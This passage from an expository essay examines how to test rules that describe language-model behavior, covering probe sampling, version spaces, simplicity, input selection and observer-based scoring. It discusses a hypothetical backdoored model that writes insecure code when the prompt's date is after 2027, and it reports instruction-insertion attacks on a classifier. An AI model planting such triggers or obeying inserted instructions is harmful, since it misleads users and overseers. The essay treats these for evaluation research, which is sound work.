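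Sherburn and colleagues faced milder versions of the problem in ArticulateRules. Their ordinary inputs were all in lower case, so they needed altered inputs like "DOG" to tell whether a rule about "dog" was case-sensitive. Even with altered inputs, some alternative rules always remain untested. A classifier might match "contains the word 'lizard'" on every altered input but respond to either "lizard" or "zyrpluk", a word the researchers made up. The two rules make different predictions only on inputs that contain "zyrpluk" without "lizard", which nobody has a reason to test.

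Their own results showed less exotic differences. They trained GPT-3 on inputs altered in various ways, left out one kind, and tested the model on that kind. When the missing kind was inserted instructions, the model labeled more than 90 percent of the inputs correctly for all ten rule functions. It did so for only six when the missing kind was extra spaces, as in "fro g", and for three when it was Markdown, the symbols that mark text as bold or italic. An investigator who had tried every alteration except Markdown would have had good evidence for rules that then predicted the model's labels poorly on Markdown inputs.

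### How many random probes it takes

If two rules disagree on a fraction *d* of inputs, a probe chosen at random has a probability of 1 − *d* of missing the difference. The probability that *n* independent probes all miss it is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If two rules disagree on 1 percent of inputs, 299 random probes have a 95 percent chance of including at least one input where they disagree. The number of probes needed for that chance is roughly 3 ÷ *d*, where *d* is the fraction of inputs on which the rules disagree, so it rises to about 3,000 if they disagree on one input in a thousand.

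Suppose the lizard classifier's inputs are five words picked at random from a list of 1,000. "Contains 'lizard'" and "starts with 'lizard'" disagree only when "lizard" appears later in the input but not first, which happens in 0.4 percent of inputs. An investigator would need about 750 random probes for a 95 percent chance of seeing the difference, but one probe written to test for it would be enough. Random probes would never expose the differences involving "DOG" and "zyrpluk", because the list contains no capital letters or made-up words.

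A similar calculation works for a whole list of candidate rules. Aaronson explains it in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), following a 1984 result by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction *ε* of inputs. The probability that a particular bad rule fits *n* random probes is less than (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If the list *H* contains |*H*| rules, at most |*H*| of them are bad, so the probability that any bad rule fits all the probes is less than |*H*|(1 − *ε*)ⁿ. This is at most |*H*|*e*^(−*εn*), because 1 − *ε* is never more than *e*^(−*ε*). To keep that below a chosen risk *δ*, the investigator needs

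*n* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)) ÷ *ε*

For 1,000 rules, with *ε* at 1 percent and *δ* at 5 percent, this is (6.91 + 3.00) ÷ 0.01, or about 990 probes. After that many probes, the investigator can be 95 percent confident that every rule still on the list is right on at least 99 percent of inputs.

The table shows the formula's results for longer lists, again with *δ* at 5 percent. In the last two rows, every string of words from a 10,000-word vocabulary counts as a candidate rule, although nearly all such strings are nonsense.

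| Candidate rules | Probes for 99% accuracy | Probes for 99.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, chosen in advance | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 rules | 990 | 9,900 |
| 1,000,000 rules | 1,680 | 16,810 |
| Every 10-word sentence | 9,510 | 95,100 |
| Every 20-word sentence | 18,720 | 187,200 |

The numbers grow slowly because the formula uses the logarithm of the list's length. Each extra word in the sentence adds about 920 probes to the middle column. The list's length matters only if the investigator uses the same probes to choose a rule and to test it. An investigator who tests the chosen rule on fresh probes needs only the 300 in the first row, however many rules they considered.

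However, the formula never guarantees a perfect rule, because no finite number of random probes can reduce *ε* to zero. It also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the probes, which Aaronson considers its most serious drawback. He compares this kind of learning to studying for an exam with last year's problems. Doing well on those problems means that the student is ready for similar ones, just as 300 correct predictions about lower-case strings are evidence about other lower-case strings.

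### The rules still standing

The candidate rules that fit every answer so far make up the *version space*. Each new probe removes the rules that predict it wrongly. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) counts the answer to a new input as settled by the evidence only if all the remaining rules agree on it. Suppose the lizard classifier has only three candidate rules, "contains 'lizard'", "starts with 'lizard'" and "contains an animal", and all three fit the first four answers. They agree about *lizard frog river cloud lamp*, so the evidence settles that input, but they disagree about *dog stone river cloud lamp*. Someone who only needs predictions for inputs on which the rules agree doesn't need to narrow the version space further.

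This works because the list of candidates is short. It can also work for some infinite sets of rules. "It approves applicants whose income is between *a* and *b*" covers infinitely many rules, but none of them approves a poor applicant and a rich one while rejecting someone in between. The *VC-dimension* of a set of rules is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. The income rules have a VC-dimension of two. A version of Valiant's result holds for any set of rules with a finite VC-dimension.

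If a rule can be an English sentence of any length, someone can always write one that fits what a model does on the probes by listing the exceptions. They can also write two such sentences that make opposite predictions about the next input, so the version space, meaning all the English rules that fit the probes, doesn't determine what the model will do on untested inputs. Fresh probes can still show that a particular rule is mostly right on similar inputs, but the investigator needs some further reason to choose between that rule and its rivals on other inputs.

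### Preferring the shorter rule

People usually choose the simplest rule that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. The table above supports this choice. There are far fewer short sentences than long ones, so it is less likely that any of the short ones fits a thousand probes by luck. This argument holds even if the world isn't simple, and it is a good reason to distrust a rule with a long list of exceptions.

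But the length of a rule depends on the words available. Suppose "lizpluk" means "the word 'lizard' or the word 'zyrpluk'". Then "contains a lizpluk" is as short as "contains a lizard", and a speaker with no separate word for "lizard" would have to state the ordinary rule as "contains a lizpluk other than 'zyrpluk'". Goodman made the same point about colors. If "bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, then "green" means grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Defined this way, "green" mentions a date just as "grue" does when defined in English, so mentioning a date is not enough reason to reject "grue".

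Aaronson replies that vocabulary matters less as rules become more complicated. A speaker who lacks the word "green" can define it once and then reuse it, so changing the vocabulary usually adds only a fixed length to the description. That added length matters little for a theory that fills a book, but a stated rule is often a single sentence, and the definitions may be longer than the rule.

The vocabulary problem matters in practice because what is simple for a model may not be simple for its investigator. Language models process text as tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. "Dog" and "DOG" are the same word to a person but may be unrelated tokens to a model, so responding to only one of them could be simpler for the model than responding to both. Sherburn and colleagues tried using only single-token words, in case the division into tokens was affecting GPT-3's accuracy,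 but this made no significant difference.

There is some evidence that neural networks favor simple behavior. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites indications that modern models are biased toward functions that a short computer program could produce. It also cites a proof that, in one type of network, a disproportionate share of the possible settings compute functions that a much smaller network could compute. This supports preferring simple rules, although a short program doesn't always have a short description in English.

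Whoever writes the rules may also be biased toward unnecessary assumptions. Sun and Saparov (2025) found in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* that the models they tested often explained all the observations but used more assumptions than necessary. In one example, the simplest explanation includes "all rodents are mammals", and a worse one replaces it with separate statements about rats and squirrels. They score an explanation by the average number of times each of its statements helps explain an observation, divided by the same average for the simplest explanation. The simplest explanation has three statements, each used three times. The worse one has five statements used ten times in total, for an average of two, so it scores 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

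### Preferring the likelier rule

Simplicity may be only a rough guide to which rule is more likely. Investigators can also use what they know about the model's training and about other models. Sherburn and colleagues dismiss "zyrpluk" on these grounds, because they think it logically possible that a model would respond to the word but unlikely given what models learn from ordinary text.

In probability theory, evidence changes the odds between two rules only to the extent that one of them predicted it better:

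new odds = old odds × (probability of the answers under rule 1 ÷ probability of the answers under rule 2)

If both rules predicted every answer, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. An investigator who initially thought the "lizard" rule 10,000 times as likely as the "lizard or zyrpluk" rule should still think so after a million ordinary probes. The probes may have eliminated many other rules, but the preference between these two comes entirely from the investigator's initial judgment.

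Goodman's own solution was a judgment of this kind. He held that people should prefer "green" because it is better *entrenched*, meaning they have used it in many more past predictions than "grue". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which applies the puzzle to neural networks, points out that this history could be an accident, for all anyone knows. The history of predictions about language models is also short. Experience with earlier models is a reasonable guide to common behavior but a poor guide to backdoors, because someone who plants a backdoor will choose a trigger that investigators consider unlikely.

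### Reporting every rule that fits

An investigator could report all the surviving rules instead of choosing one. Joshi and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers making claims about a model's internals state which hypotheses their experiments can't distinguish. They compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, one magnetized, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

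Finding every rule that fits is hard even when the full list is finite. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave language models problems for which a computer could list every valid answer. In one, a model saw stacks of blocks from above and had to propose arrangements that would look the same from there, though a side view would have distinguished them. When 125 arrangements fitted, three of the leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) proposed only valid ones, but they repeated themselves so often that in 125 attempts they found only 65 to 79 percent of the arrangements. On a problem about cause and effect with 160 valid answers, they found 58 to 72 percent.

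The same models favored simple answers in a third task, where they proposed logical formulas relating two yes-or-no inputs to an output. At first, none of the seven models found any of the valid formulas with more than three logical operators. When Chen, Lin and colleagues asked for formulas of a specified complexity, four models found some, but the best found only 17 percent. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 patterns of output, so many long formulas must make the same predictions as shorter ones, which makes the omission less serious. But a model that stops at short rules could miss a long one that predicts something different.

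An investigator can't list every English rule that fits a language model's behavior, but can list the few that seem plausible and give an input for which they predict different behavior. This set of rules needs two scores: how often the rules all agree on new inputs, and how often the model does what they predict when they agree. With only the second score, an investigator could raise it by adding rules until they agreed so rarely that the set made almost no predictions.

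### Reporting one rule and its range

The remaining option is to report one rule and the range of inputs the investigator tested it on. For example, the report could say, "On strings of five common English words in lower case, the model answers 'True' if the string contains 'lizard'." This statement doesn't cover "DOG" or "zyrpluk". If the rule correctly predicted the model's answers to 300 fresh random probes, the earlier calculation supports it within this range.

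A rule should cover more than the tested inputs, because a rule about only those inputs wouldn't help predict the model's behavior on new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the similar example "all men in this room are third sons". Even if this is true, it is no reason to expect the next man who enters to be a third son.

Describing the range also brings back a version of Goodman's problem. The lower-case strings were also short, in English and sent before a certain date, and the investigator has to decide which of these facts to mention. Publishing the procedure that generated the probes helps readers judge whether their own inputs resemble the probes. A report that describes the tested range is usually the most useful kind, especially if it also names any serious rival rules. But people often want predictions for inputs outside the range, and for those they still have to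 rely on simplicity or prior knowledge.

### Models that follow no short rule

In the cases so far, one candidate rule has been exactly right. That is realistic for a classifier trained on a one-line rule, but probably not for most behavior of a general language model. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) describes such a model as a huge collection of probabilistic laws that connect a sequence of tokens to the next token. Unlike the laws of physics, these laws are very complex and depend strongly on context. On this view, any sentence about when the model refuses or flatters is an approximation.

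A model designed to be interpretable can still have long rules. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B so that the score it gives each possible next token exactly equals the sum of contributions from concepts people can understand, plus a remainder. Their library contains over 33,000 concepts. Although the sum is exact, a one-sentence version would usually have to leave out most of its terms.

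When every rule is approximate, several can be equally good. Two rules for a yes-or-no behavior might each fail on 5 percent of inputs but never on the same input, so they would disagree on 10 percent. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term *Rashomon effect* for a similar situation, in which different statistical models predict the same data about equally well but suggest different explanations. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a hiring model, the rules "it favors applicants with long careers" and "it favors older applicants" might both be right on 95 percent of inputs. Those scores alone would be no reason to believe either account of what the model responds to.

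A score for approximate rules has to give partial credit, but plain agreement can give far too much. "Lizard" appears in only 0.5 percent of the five-word strings drawn from a list of 1,000 words, so the useless rule "it never answers 'True'" is right on 99.5 percent of inputs. The rule "starts with 'lizard'" is right on 99.6 percent, yet it misses 80 percent of the inputs that the classifier accepts. Dividing its gain over the useless rule by the largest possible gain, as the normalized simulatability gain does for observers, gives it a score of 20 percent. Reporting missed inputs and false alarms separately also helps.

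Sun and Saparov's score can't be used for this purpose because it gives zero to any explanation that doesn't cover all the observations. Adding exceptions to a rule can often make it cover more of them, but an exception based on one or two probes may only describe randomness in the model's answers. New probes would show whether the exception improves predictions enough to justify the extra words.

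Where a rule's errors fall also matters. A rule about refusals with 99 percent overall agreement might fail on scattered borderline cases or on every request about poisons. If it fails on poisons, reporting agreement separately for each kind of input would show 0 percent agreement there. Sherburn and colleagues' standard is better suited to finding such failures, because they looked for at least 90 percent accuracy on kinds of alteration that the model had not seen in training.

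## How to choose the inputs to test on

The same rule can look perfect or worthless depending on the test inputs. Sherburn and colleagues trained GPT-3 on ordinary strings of words until its labels for new ordinary strings always matched the rule "contains the word *W*". They then tested it on strings altered in ways that had not appeared in its training.

| Probe inputs | Labels that matched "contains the word *W*" |
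|---|---|
| Ordinary strings | 100% |
| Strings with extra spaces inside words | 55% |
| Strings with Markdown symbols | 45% |
| Strings containing an instruction, such as "Label this as True" | 0% |

Each figure for altered strings comes from about 20 inputs, so the difference between 55 and 45 percent means little. An investigator could also change the rule's score substantially by changing the mix of inputs. If 97 percent of the inputs were ordinary strings and 1 percent came from each of the other rows, the rule would score 98 percent. With equal numbers from each row, it would score 50 percent.

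The rule "does not contain the word *W*" scored 100 percent on all four kinds of input. This may not mean that GPT-3 had learned it better than the other rules. When an input includes an instruction to answer "True" and the rule also predicts "True", the model gives the predicted answer whether it follows the rule or the instruction. A probe that is hard for one rule may therefore not test another.

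### Editing an input

The easiest way to make a test input is to change an input that already has an explanation. One older method inserts a random word before an adjective or a verb. Mayne and colleagues object that the word is often irrelevant and that the new sentence may not make sense. If the word is irrelevant, the model will usually give the same answer, and almost any rule will predict that. The method is useful mainly when the answer changes, because the explanation probably left something out.

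Changing one meaningful feature, such as a patient's age, is more informative. But Mayne and colleagues consider single changes too small a test, because features can interact. Suppose one rule says a model flags patients who are over 60, have chest pain, or both, and a rival rule says it flags patients with exactly one of these features. For a young patient without chest pain, changing either feature alone leads to the same prediction under both rules. The predictions differ only when both features change, so that change is needed to show which rule is right.

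Automatic edits can also produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier single-feature method to their own datasets, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer about her may reveal little about how it treats real patients. The method also produced an executive who earned less than $3,000 a month, but this is a weaker example because such people could exist, even though the dataset contains none.

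### Questions written by a language model

Most questions people ask a model aren't tables of features, so there is no obvious feature to change. Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read each explanation and write new questions that it seemed to answer. They generated ten questions for each StrategyQA explanation. They compared these with questions from Polyjuice, an older program that edits the original question without considering the explanation. Among the questions that observers could answer from the explanation, pairs from the GPT models shared about a third of their distinct words on average, compared with two thirds for pairs from Polyjuice. Using both GPT models produced more variety than using either alone.

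But a new question can differ so much from the original that it tests knowledge the explanation doesn't cover. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, an observer needs to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. If the model wrongly assigns the bill two grams, it will answer "no", and an observer who knows that the real weight is about one gram will predict "yes". The explanation then loses credit even though the model compared weights as it had described.

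An investigator could ask the model separately what a dollar bill weighs and give the observer its answer. Chen and colleagues chose not to check the model's knowledge for every question because that would take too long. They told observers to use their own knowledge instead, so their precision score partly measures whether people's factual beliefs match the model's answers.

Questions written from an explanation are also unlikely to test factors that the explanation omits. If a hiring model's explanation is that it chose an applicant for her experience, a question writer will vary her experience but probably not her gender. Rival explanations also get different questions, which makes their scores hard to compare. A fairer method would pool the questions for all the rival explanations and test each explanation on the whole pool.

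### Records that already exist

Mayne and colleagues took their probes from existing datasets. They converted numbers such as age into ranges, then paired each record with others that differed in at most two features. They also required the neighboring records to have a mix of correct answers, so that a patient with heart disease would have some neighbors without it. This design addresses all three of their criticisms of earlier probes because two features can interact, the combinations of features occur in the data, and the new case is close enough to the old one for the explanation to apply.

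The method skips any record with fewer than ten close neighbors, so it leaves out unusual patients, whose diagnoses may be the hardest to predict. It also can't test a combination of features that is missing from the data but might appear in use. Some of the data was less natural than the rest, because the employee records were synthetic and a program generated the self-driving car dilemmas.

To check the effect of distance, Mayne and colleagues made new sets of pairs that differed in up to one, three or five features. The normalized simulatability gain for Qwen3-32B's explanations fell steadily as the differences increased. We would expect this if explanations mainly describe how the model treats cases like the one explained. The decline also means that an investigator can raise a score by choosing test inputs closer to the explained case, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing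 the distance.

For questions that don't come from tables, Mayne and colleagues had a language model change the main concepts in questions from a benchmark about social stereotypes, with instructions to keep the situations possible. On the resulting 2,013 pairs, the gain was 9.4 percent for Qwen3-32B and 2.9 percent for Gemma-3-27B, compared with about 35 percent for both in the main experiment. The new way of making probes may have caused the drop. The subject may also have caused it, since explanations had done badly on the car dilemmas too.

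### Inputs designed to break the rule

An investigator can also look for inputs on which the rule is likely to fail. Sherburn and colleagues tried 15 kinds of adversarial input on GPT-3 before giving it any extra training. The table shows how often some of these kinds led GPT-3 to give a label that didn't match the intended rule.

| Alteration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Inserting an instruction | 92.9% |
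| Adding Markdown symbols | 67.6% |
| Adding spaces inside words | 66.7% |
| Changing the part of speech ("Paris" to "Parisian") | 66.2% |
| Changing upper and lower case | 63.8% |
| Using a synonym | 54.6% |
| Moving a word | 31.9% |

GPT-3 already mislabeled about a quarter of the ordinary inputs, so moving a word added few errors. The ranking is also specific to an old model that wasn't trained to follow a developer's instructions over a stranger's, so an investigator would have to measure it again for a current model.

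Some of these failures may come from how the rule is worded. Sherburn and colleagues didn't count "scr ipts" as the word "scripts" or "CONNECT" as "connect". A model that ignores spacing and case would get such inputs wrong under their rule, but it might consistently follow the looser rule "contains the word, however it is typed". An investigator who wants to describe the model should try the looser rule on fresh inputs before concluding that the model follows no rule. Someone testing whether the model learned the intended rule can't loosen the rule this way.

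### Probes that separate rival rules

Adversarial inputs are most useful when the investigator has a particular rival rule in mind. The standard example comes from the psychologist Peter Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set fitted. The rule was only that the numbers increase, but most students started with a narrower guess, such as that the numbers go up in twos.

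Suppose a student suspects that the rule is "ascending even numbers". The table compares three sets the student could propose.

| Proposed set | Prediction of "ascending even numbers" | Prediction of "ascending numbers" | Wason's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 6, 4, 2 | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| 1, 2, 3 | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |

Testing the set 1, 2, 3 distinguishes the two rules because only one of them accepts it. Both rules accept 8, 10, 12 and 14, 16, 18, so testing more sets like these doesn't help. Neither does testing 6, 4, 2, which both rules reject. As Wason pointed out, only a set that fits the real rule but breaks the narrower one can eliminate a rule that is too narrow.

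Only six students gave the right rule on their first attempt. They proposed eight sets on average before announcing it, compared with fewer than four for the 22 students whose first announcement was wrong. The six also tended to propose more sets that conflicted with their ideas than agreed with them, while the others proposed about four that agreed for every one that conflicted.

After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted that rule in more than half of the cases. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One first proposed that the middle number is the mean of the other two, and then that the third number is the second plus the difference between the first two. These rules make identical predictions, so no set of numbers could have distinguished them.

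### When confirming tests are enough

People don't always need to try examples their rule excludes, though Wason's task can give that impression. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias is a *positive test strategy*, a habit of trying cases in which the rule predicts "yes". This strategy works well if a rule is too broad, but it fails in Wason's task because the students' rules are too narrow.

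The lizard classifier answers "True" whenever the input contains the word "lizard". A positive test of a rule stated for this classifier is an input for which the rule predicts "True", and a negative test is one for which the rule predicts "False".

| Stated rule | Fault | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with "lizard" | Too narrow | None | *stone lizard river cloud lamp* |
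| Contains an animal | Too broad | *dog stone river cloud lamp* | None |
| Starts with an animal | Partly overlaps | *dog stone river cloud lamp* | *stone lizard river cloud lamp* |
| Contains no animal | No overlap | *table stone river cloud lamp* | *lizard stone river cloud lamp* |

An investigator rarely knows in advance which fault a rule has, so it makes sense to try both kinds of test, but negative tests need more care. Suppose the true rule is "contains 'lizard'" and each input is five random words from a list of 1,000, of which 20 are animals. About 95 percent of the inputs that contain an animal don't contain "lizard", so nearly any positive test would refute "contains an animal". But negative tests chosen at random would rarely refute "starts with 'lizard'". A good negative test is a near miss, an input that breaks one condition of the rule and keeps everything else the same.

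Chen and colleagues' precision score has the same weakness as the students' tests, because it leaves out the questions that would show an explanation to be too narrow.

### How well models choose their own tests

The choice of tests matters more when a language model does the investigating, because the same model may propose the rule and decide how to test it. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FalsifyBench*, turned Wason's task into a word game to study how models do both. For example, a model might be given the names of three vertebrates and have to discover that the hidden category is "animal". If it suspects "vertebrate", it can learn that the category is wider by naming three insects, but not by naming more vertebrates. The model can propose up to 20 tests or guesses, and another copy of the same model answers them.

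The 12 models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat found the category in 75 percent of its games, and only 27 percent of its tests were positive ones. The models without extended reasoning used positive tests 66 to 82 percent of the time, and the best of them found the category in only 41 percent of games. Across all 12 models, those that used more positive tests generally won fewer games (rank correlation −0.78). The copies answering the questions sometimes made mistakes, but Bertolazzi and colleagues found no clear sign that these mistakes affected which models won.

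The games were designed so that a model's first idea would usually be too narrow. Negative tests help in that situation, so the results don't show that they are better for every rule. Negative tests also aren't enough if the model has no good ideas to test. In 92 percent of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat at some point considered a rule about spelling, such as all the names starting with the same letter, although the categories had nothing to do with spelling.

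Telling a model to avoid confirmation bias may not prevent it. In *Numberwang*, a small pilot study of models from late 2024, the instructions warned against this bias and asked for tests that could prove a hypothesis wrong. The 11 models still found an average of only 11 percent of the hidden rules about lists of numbers. When the evidence contradicted a rule, some models added special cases to it rather than giving it up. The instructions also said to remove each condition of a rule in turn to see whether it was necessary, which is still good advice for anyone testing a rule.

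In BBQ-Bench, a benchmark by Wu, Zhang and Zhang, models can send any input they like to a hidden function and see the output. Gemini 3 Pro worked out 92.5 percent of the functions, more than a group of first-year students at MIT did. Models seemed to fail mostly because they settled on one kind of hypothesis too early and then chose inputs that couldn't contradict it.

In one task, the function moved each letter of a string forward in the alphabet. The alphabetically lowest letter moved one place, the next lowest moved two, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept submitting strings whose letters were in alphabetical order. On these strings, the function gives the same output as a simpler rule that moves the first letter one place, the second letter two, and so on. GPT-4.1 adopted the simpler rule and kept collecting evidence for it. It didn't try a string in a different order until its nineteenth query.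 The result contradicted the simpler rule, but GPT-4.1 didn't detect the contradiction.

Data chosen this way can be worse than no data. GPT-4.1 guessed the function correctly in 13 of 200 attempts with only the few examples that came with the task. Wu and colleagues then ran ten trials in which it could also make its own queries, and deleted its notes after each round so that old mistakes couldn't carry over. It succeeded in one trial, using only the original examples, and failed in the other nine despite making up to 50 queries.

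BBQ-Bench also shows how test inputs can reveal the rule. To check whether a model had understood a function, Wu and colleagues asked it to predict the outputs for a set of test inputs. In one task, the function detected the letters "ab" next to each other. GPT-5.1's best guess had been about repeated letters, but it switched to the correct rule after seeing how many of the test inputs contained "ab". The person or model stating the rule should therefore do so before seeing any test inputs.

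### Counterexamples and teaching sets

In the 1980s, Dana Angluin analyzed idealized versions of these games, in which a learner tries to discover a hidden rule by asking different kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks how the rule treats one input, as in an ordinary probe. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete rule and finds out either that it is correct or that it fails on a particular input, called a counterexample.

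Another BBQ-Bench function outputs 1 for numbers greater than 58 and 0 for all others. Suppose a learner knows that the function has a cutoff, which is a whole number from 1 to 100. The learner can find it with at most seven membership queries by starting near the middle and halving the remaining range each time. Gemini 3 Pro used this strategy. With an equivalence query, the learner might propose "greater than 50" and get back the counterexample 55, for which the function outputs 0. That rules out every cutoff below 55.

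Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a language model with certainty, because that would require knowing the model's behavior on every input. Investigators can approximate an answer by testing new random inputs or having someone search for a counterexample. The guesses in FalsifyBench are a weaker kind of equivalence query, because a player who guesses wrong doesn't get a counterexample.

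Someone who already knows the correct rule only has to choose examples that would reveal it to others. Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns studied this problem in the 1990s. A *teaching set* is a set of labeled examples that only one rule on a given list fits. For the cutoff function, two examples are enough: 58 gives 0 and 59 gives 1. The teacher needs fewer examples than the learner because the teacher already knows where the cutoff is.

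The lizard classifier also has a teaching set of two inputs if the only candidates are "contains 'lizard'", "starts with 'lizard'" and "contains an animal". The input *stone river lizard cloud lamp*, labeled "True", eliminates the second rule. The input *dog stone river cloud lamp*, labeled "False", eliminates the third. But the teaching set grows with the list of candidates. Suppose the list also includes "contains 'lizard' or 'table'", "contains 'lizard' or 'river'" and so on for each of the other 999 words in the vocabulary. The teacher then has to show that none of those words produces a "True" without "lizard". With five words in each input, this takes 200 inputs.

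Teaching sets are most practical for implanted behaviors, because the developer knows the intended rule and can list the mistakes investigators are likely to make. For a natural behavior, the investigator can still pick inputs that separate the leading candidate rules. A rule's score on inputs chosen in either way does not estimate its accuracy in ordinary use. "Starts with 'lizard'" would score 50 percent on the two teaching examples, although it is right on 99.6 percent of random strings. An investigator can use the low score to reject the rule as an exact description and the high score to estimate how often it will mislead someone.

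### Averages and rare triggers

The choice between those two scores matters most when a rare mistake could do serious harm. Suppose a model writes secure code unless the prompt says today's date is after 2027, which happens in 0.1 percent of requests. The rule "it writes secure code" omits this exception but is right about 99.9 percent of requests. If the model handles a million requests a day, the rule mispredicts 1,000 of them. A test on 1,000 random requests has a 37 percent chance of including no prompt with such a date, and the rule would then score 100 percent.

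Now suppose another investigator has noticed the danger but described it too broadly, as "it writes insecure code if the prompt mentions any year after 2027". This rule is right about every request with the trigger but wrong about the 1 percent of other requests that mention a later year for a harmless reason.

| Way of scoring | "It writes secure code" | "It writes insecure code if the prompt mentions any year after 2027" |
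|---|---|---|
| Average over all requests | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Equal weight for requests with and without the trigger | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Score on the worse of the two groups | 0% | 99.0% |

The rule that misses the danger has the better average score, but the average counts every wrong prediction equally, and a false alarm about harmless code usually does less harm than an unexpected security hole. With these numbers, the broader rule is better to rely on if a mistake about a request with the trigger is more than about ten times as harmful as a false alarm.

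One way to allow for this is to *stratify* the probes by harm, which means dividing possible inputs into groups by how serious a mistake would be and testing each group separately. An investigator with 1,000 probes could then use 500 on requests with the trigger, whereas a random sample would contain only one on average. Reporting each group's score separately also lets readers apply their own weights. But the investigator has to know which groups to create. If the trigger is equally common in requests for every programming language, dividing coding requests by language would produce the same 99.9 percent score in every group.

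A person or a model can search for the worst case without knowing the groups in advance. They can try strange dates, unusual formats and other languages, and follow up anything that produces an odd answer. A single confirmed failure shows that a rule isn't always right. But almost every rule about a general language model will fail on some input, perhaps a page of random symbols, so an unlimited search would give nearly every rule the lowest possible score. The investigator therefore has to decide which inputs are realistic or dangerous enough to count.

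Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. A search can't provide a guarantee either, since it may have missed the trigger. A search that finds nothing is more informative when readers know how long it lasted, what kinds of input it covered, and whether it could have found a deliberately hidden trigger.

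## Whether the score measures the explanation or the observer

An observer may predict the target model's answers without using the explanation, however carefully the investigator chooses the probe inputs. For example, anyone can guess that a classifier will label a glowing film review as positive. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes this as a challenge for studies with people, because it is hard to ensure that participants rely on the explanation and not on their knowledge of the world.

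Language models have since replaced people as observers in most of this research, mainly because they are much cheaper. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation method and other settings for about $7. But a language model can also judge a film review, and it was probably trained on much of the same text as the target model.

### Observers that do the task themselves

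*ConSim* compares methods for explaining text classifiers. An observer reads a description of the task and examples of the classifier's outputs, usually with explanations, then predicts the outputs for new texts without explanations. When the classes had their real names, such as "surgeon", explanations made no clear difference to the predictions of the main observer, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. *ConSim* suggests that GPT-4o mini ignored the explanations and classified the texts itself.

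In 2026, Antonin Poché and a partly different team repeated the earlier comparison with new classifiers and a new observer, and got a broadly similar ranking of methods. They then tested three kinds of explanation. Concept explanations break a classifier's activations into patterns and list the words that activate each one most. Attributions, here from LIME, list the influential words in each example. Rationales are reasons in ordinary sentences, written here by a separate small language model, so the study doesn't test self-explanations. The four observers were Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4.

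In half of the sampled texts, the classifier's label was wrong. An observer that always gave the true label would therefore score 0.5 on average. Yet observers that saw only the task description and the class names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The score is the average of two rates:

score = ½ (agreement when the classifier is right) + ½ (agreement when the classifier is wrong)

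The first rate can't exceed 1, so it contributes at most 0.5. The second rate must contribute at least the remaining 0.2, so it must be at least 0.4. The observer therefore gave the same wrong label as the classifier for at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors. If it matched only 90 percent of the classifier's correct labels, it must have matched half of the errors.

These observers had no information about the classifier, so they can't have learned its weaknesses. More likely, the same texts are hard for different models. For example, both the classifier and the observer might answer "dentist" for a biography of a surgeon who operates on jaws.

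An observer can also score low because it does the task itself instead of predicting the classifier's output. On IMDB film reviews, observers given only the class names gave the true label more than 90 percent of the time. Whatever other information they were given, observers matched the classifier's output only 45 to 53 percent of the time. Even a perfect description of the classifier's mistakes would not help an observer that kept giving the correct label.

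Explanations of very different quality could also get the same score. For one group of biographies, one method listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist", while another listed "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence for it. Qwen's average score was 0.712 with each method. When Poché and colleagues told Qwen to reproduce the classifier's output even where Qwen would have answered differently, Qwen's scores generally fell.

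For three of the four observers, concept explanations generally raised scores by one to three points, most clearly on online comments with labels that are hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance". The fourth, Llama, did slightly worse with every kind of explanation. Poché and colleagues think the observers relied mainly on what they already knew, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove the explanations went unused. The explanations may also have contained little useful information. All four observers were small and answered without reasoning first, so stronger ones might do better.

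### Hiding the class names

*ConSim* addressed this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0". An observer may still recognize a surgeon's biography, but it can't give the right label until it works out which one stands for surgeons. With the class names hidden, explanations clearly helped GPT-4o mini.

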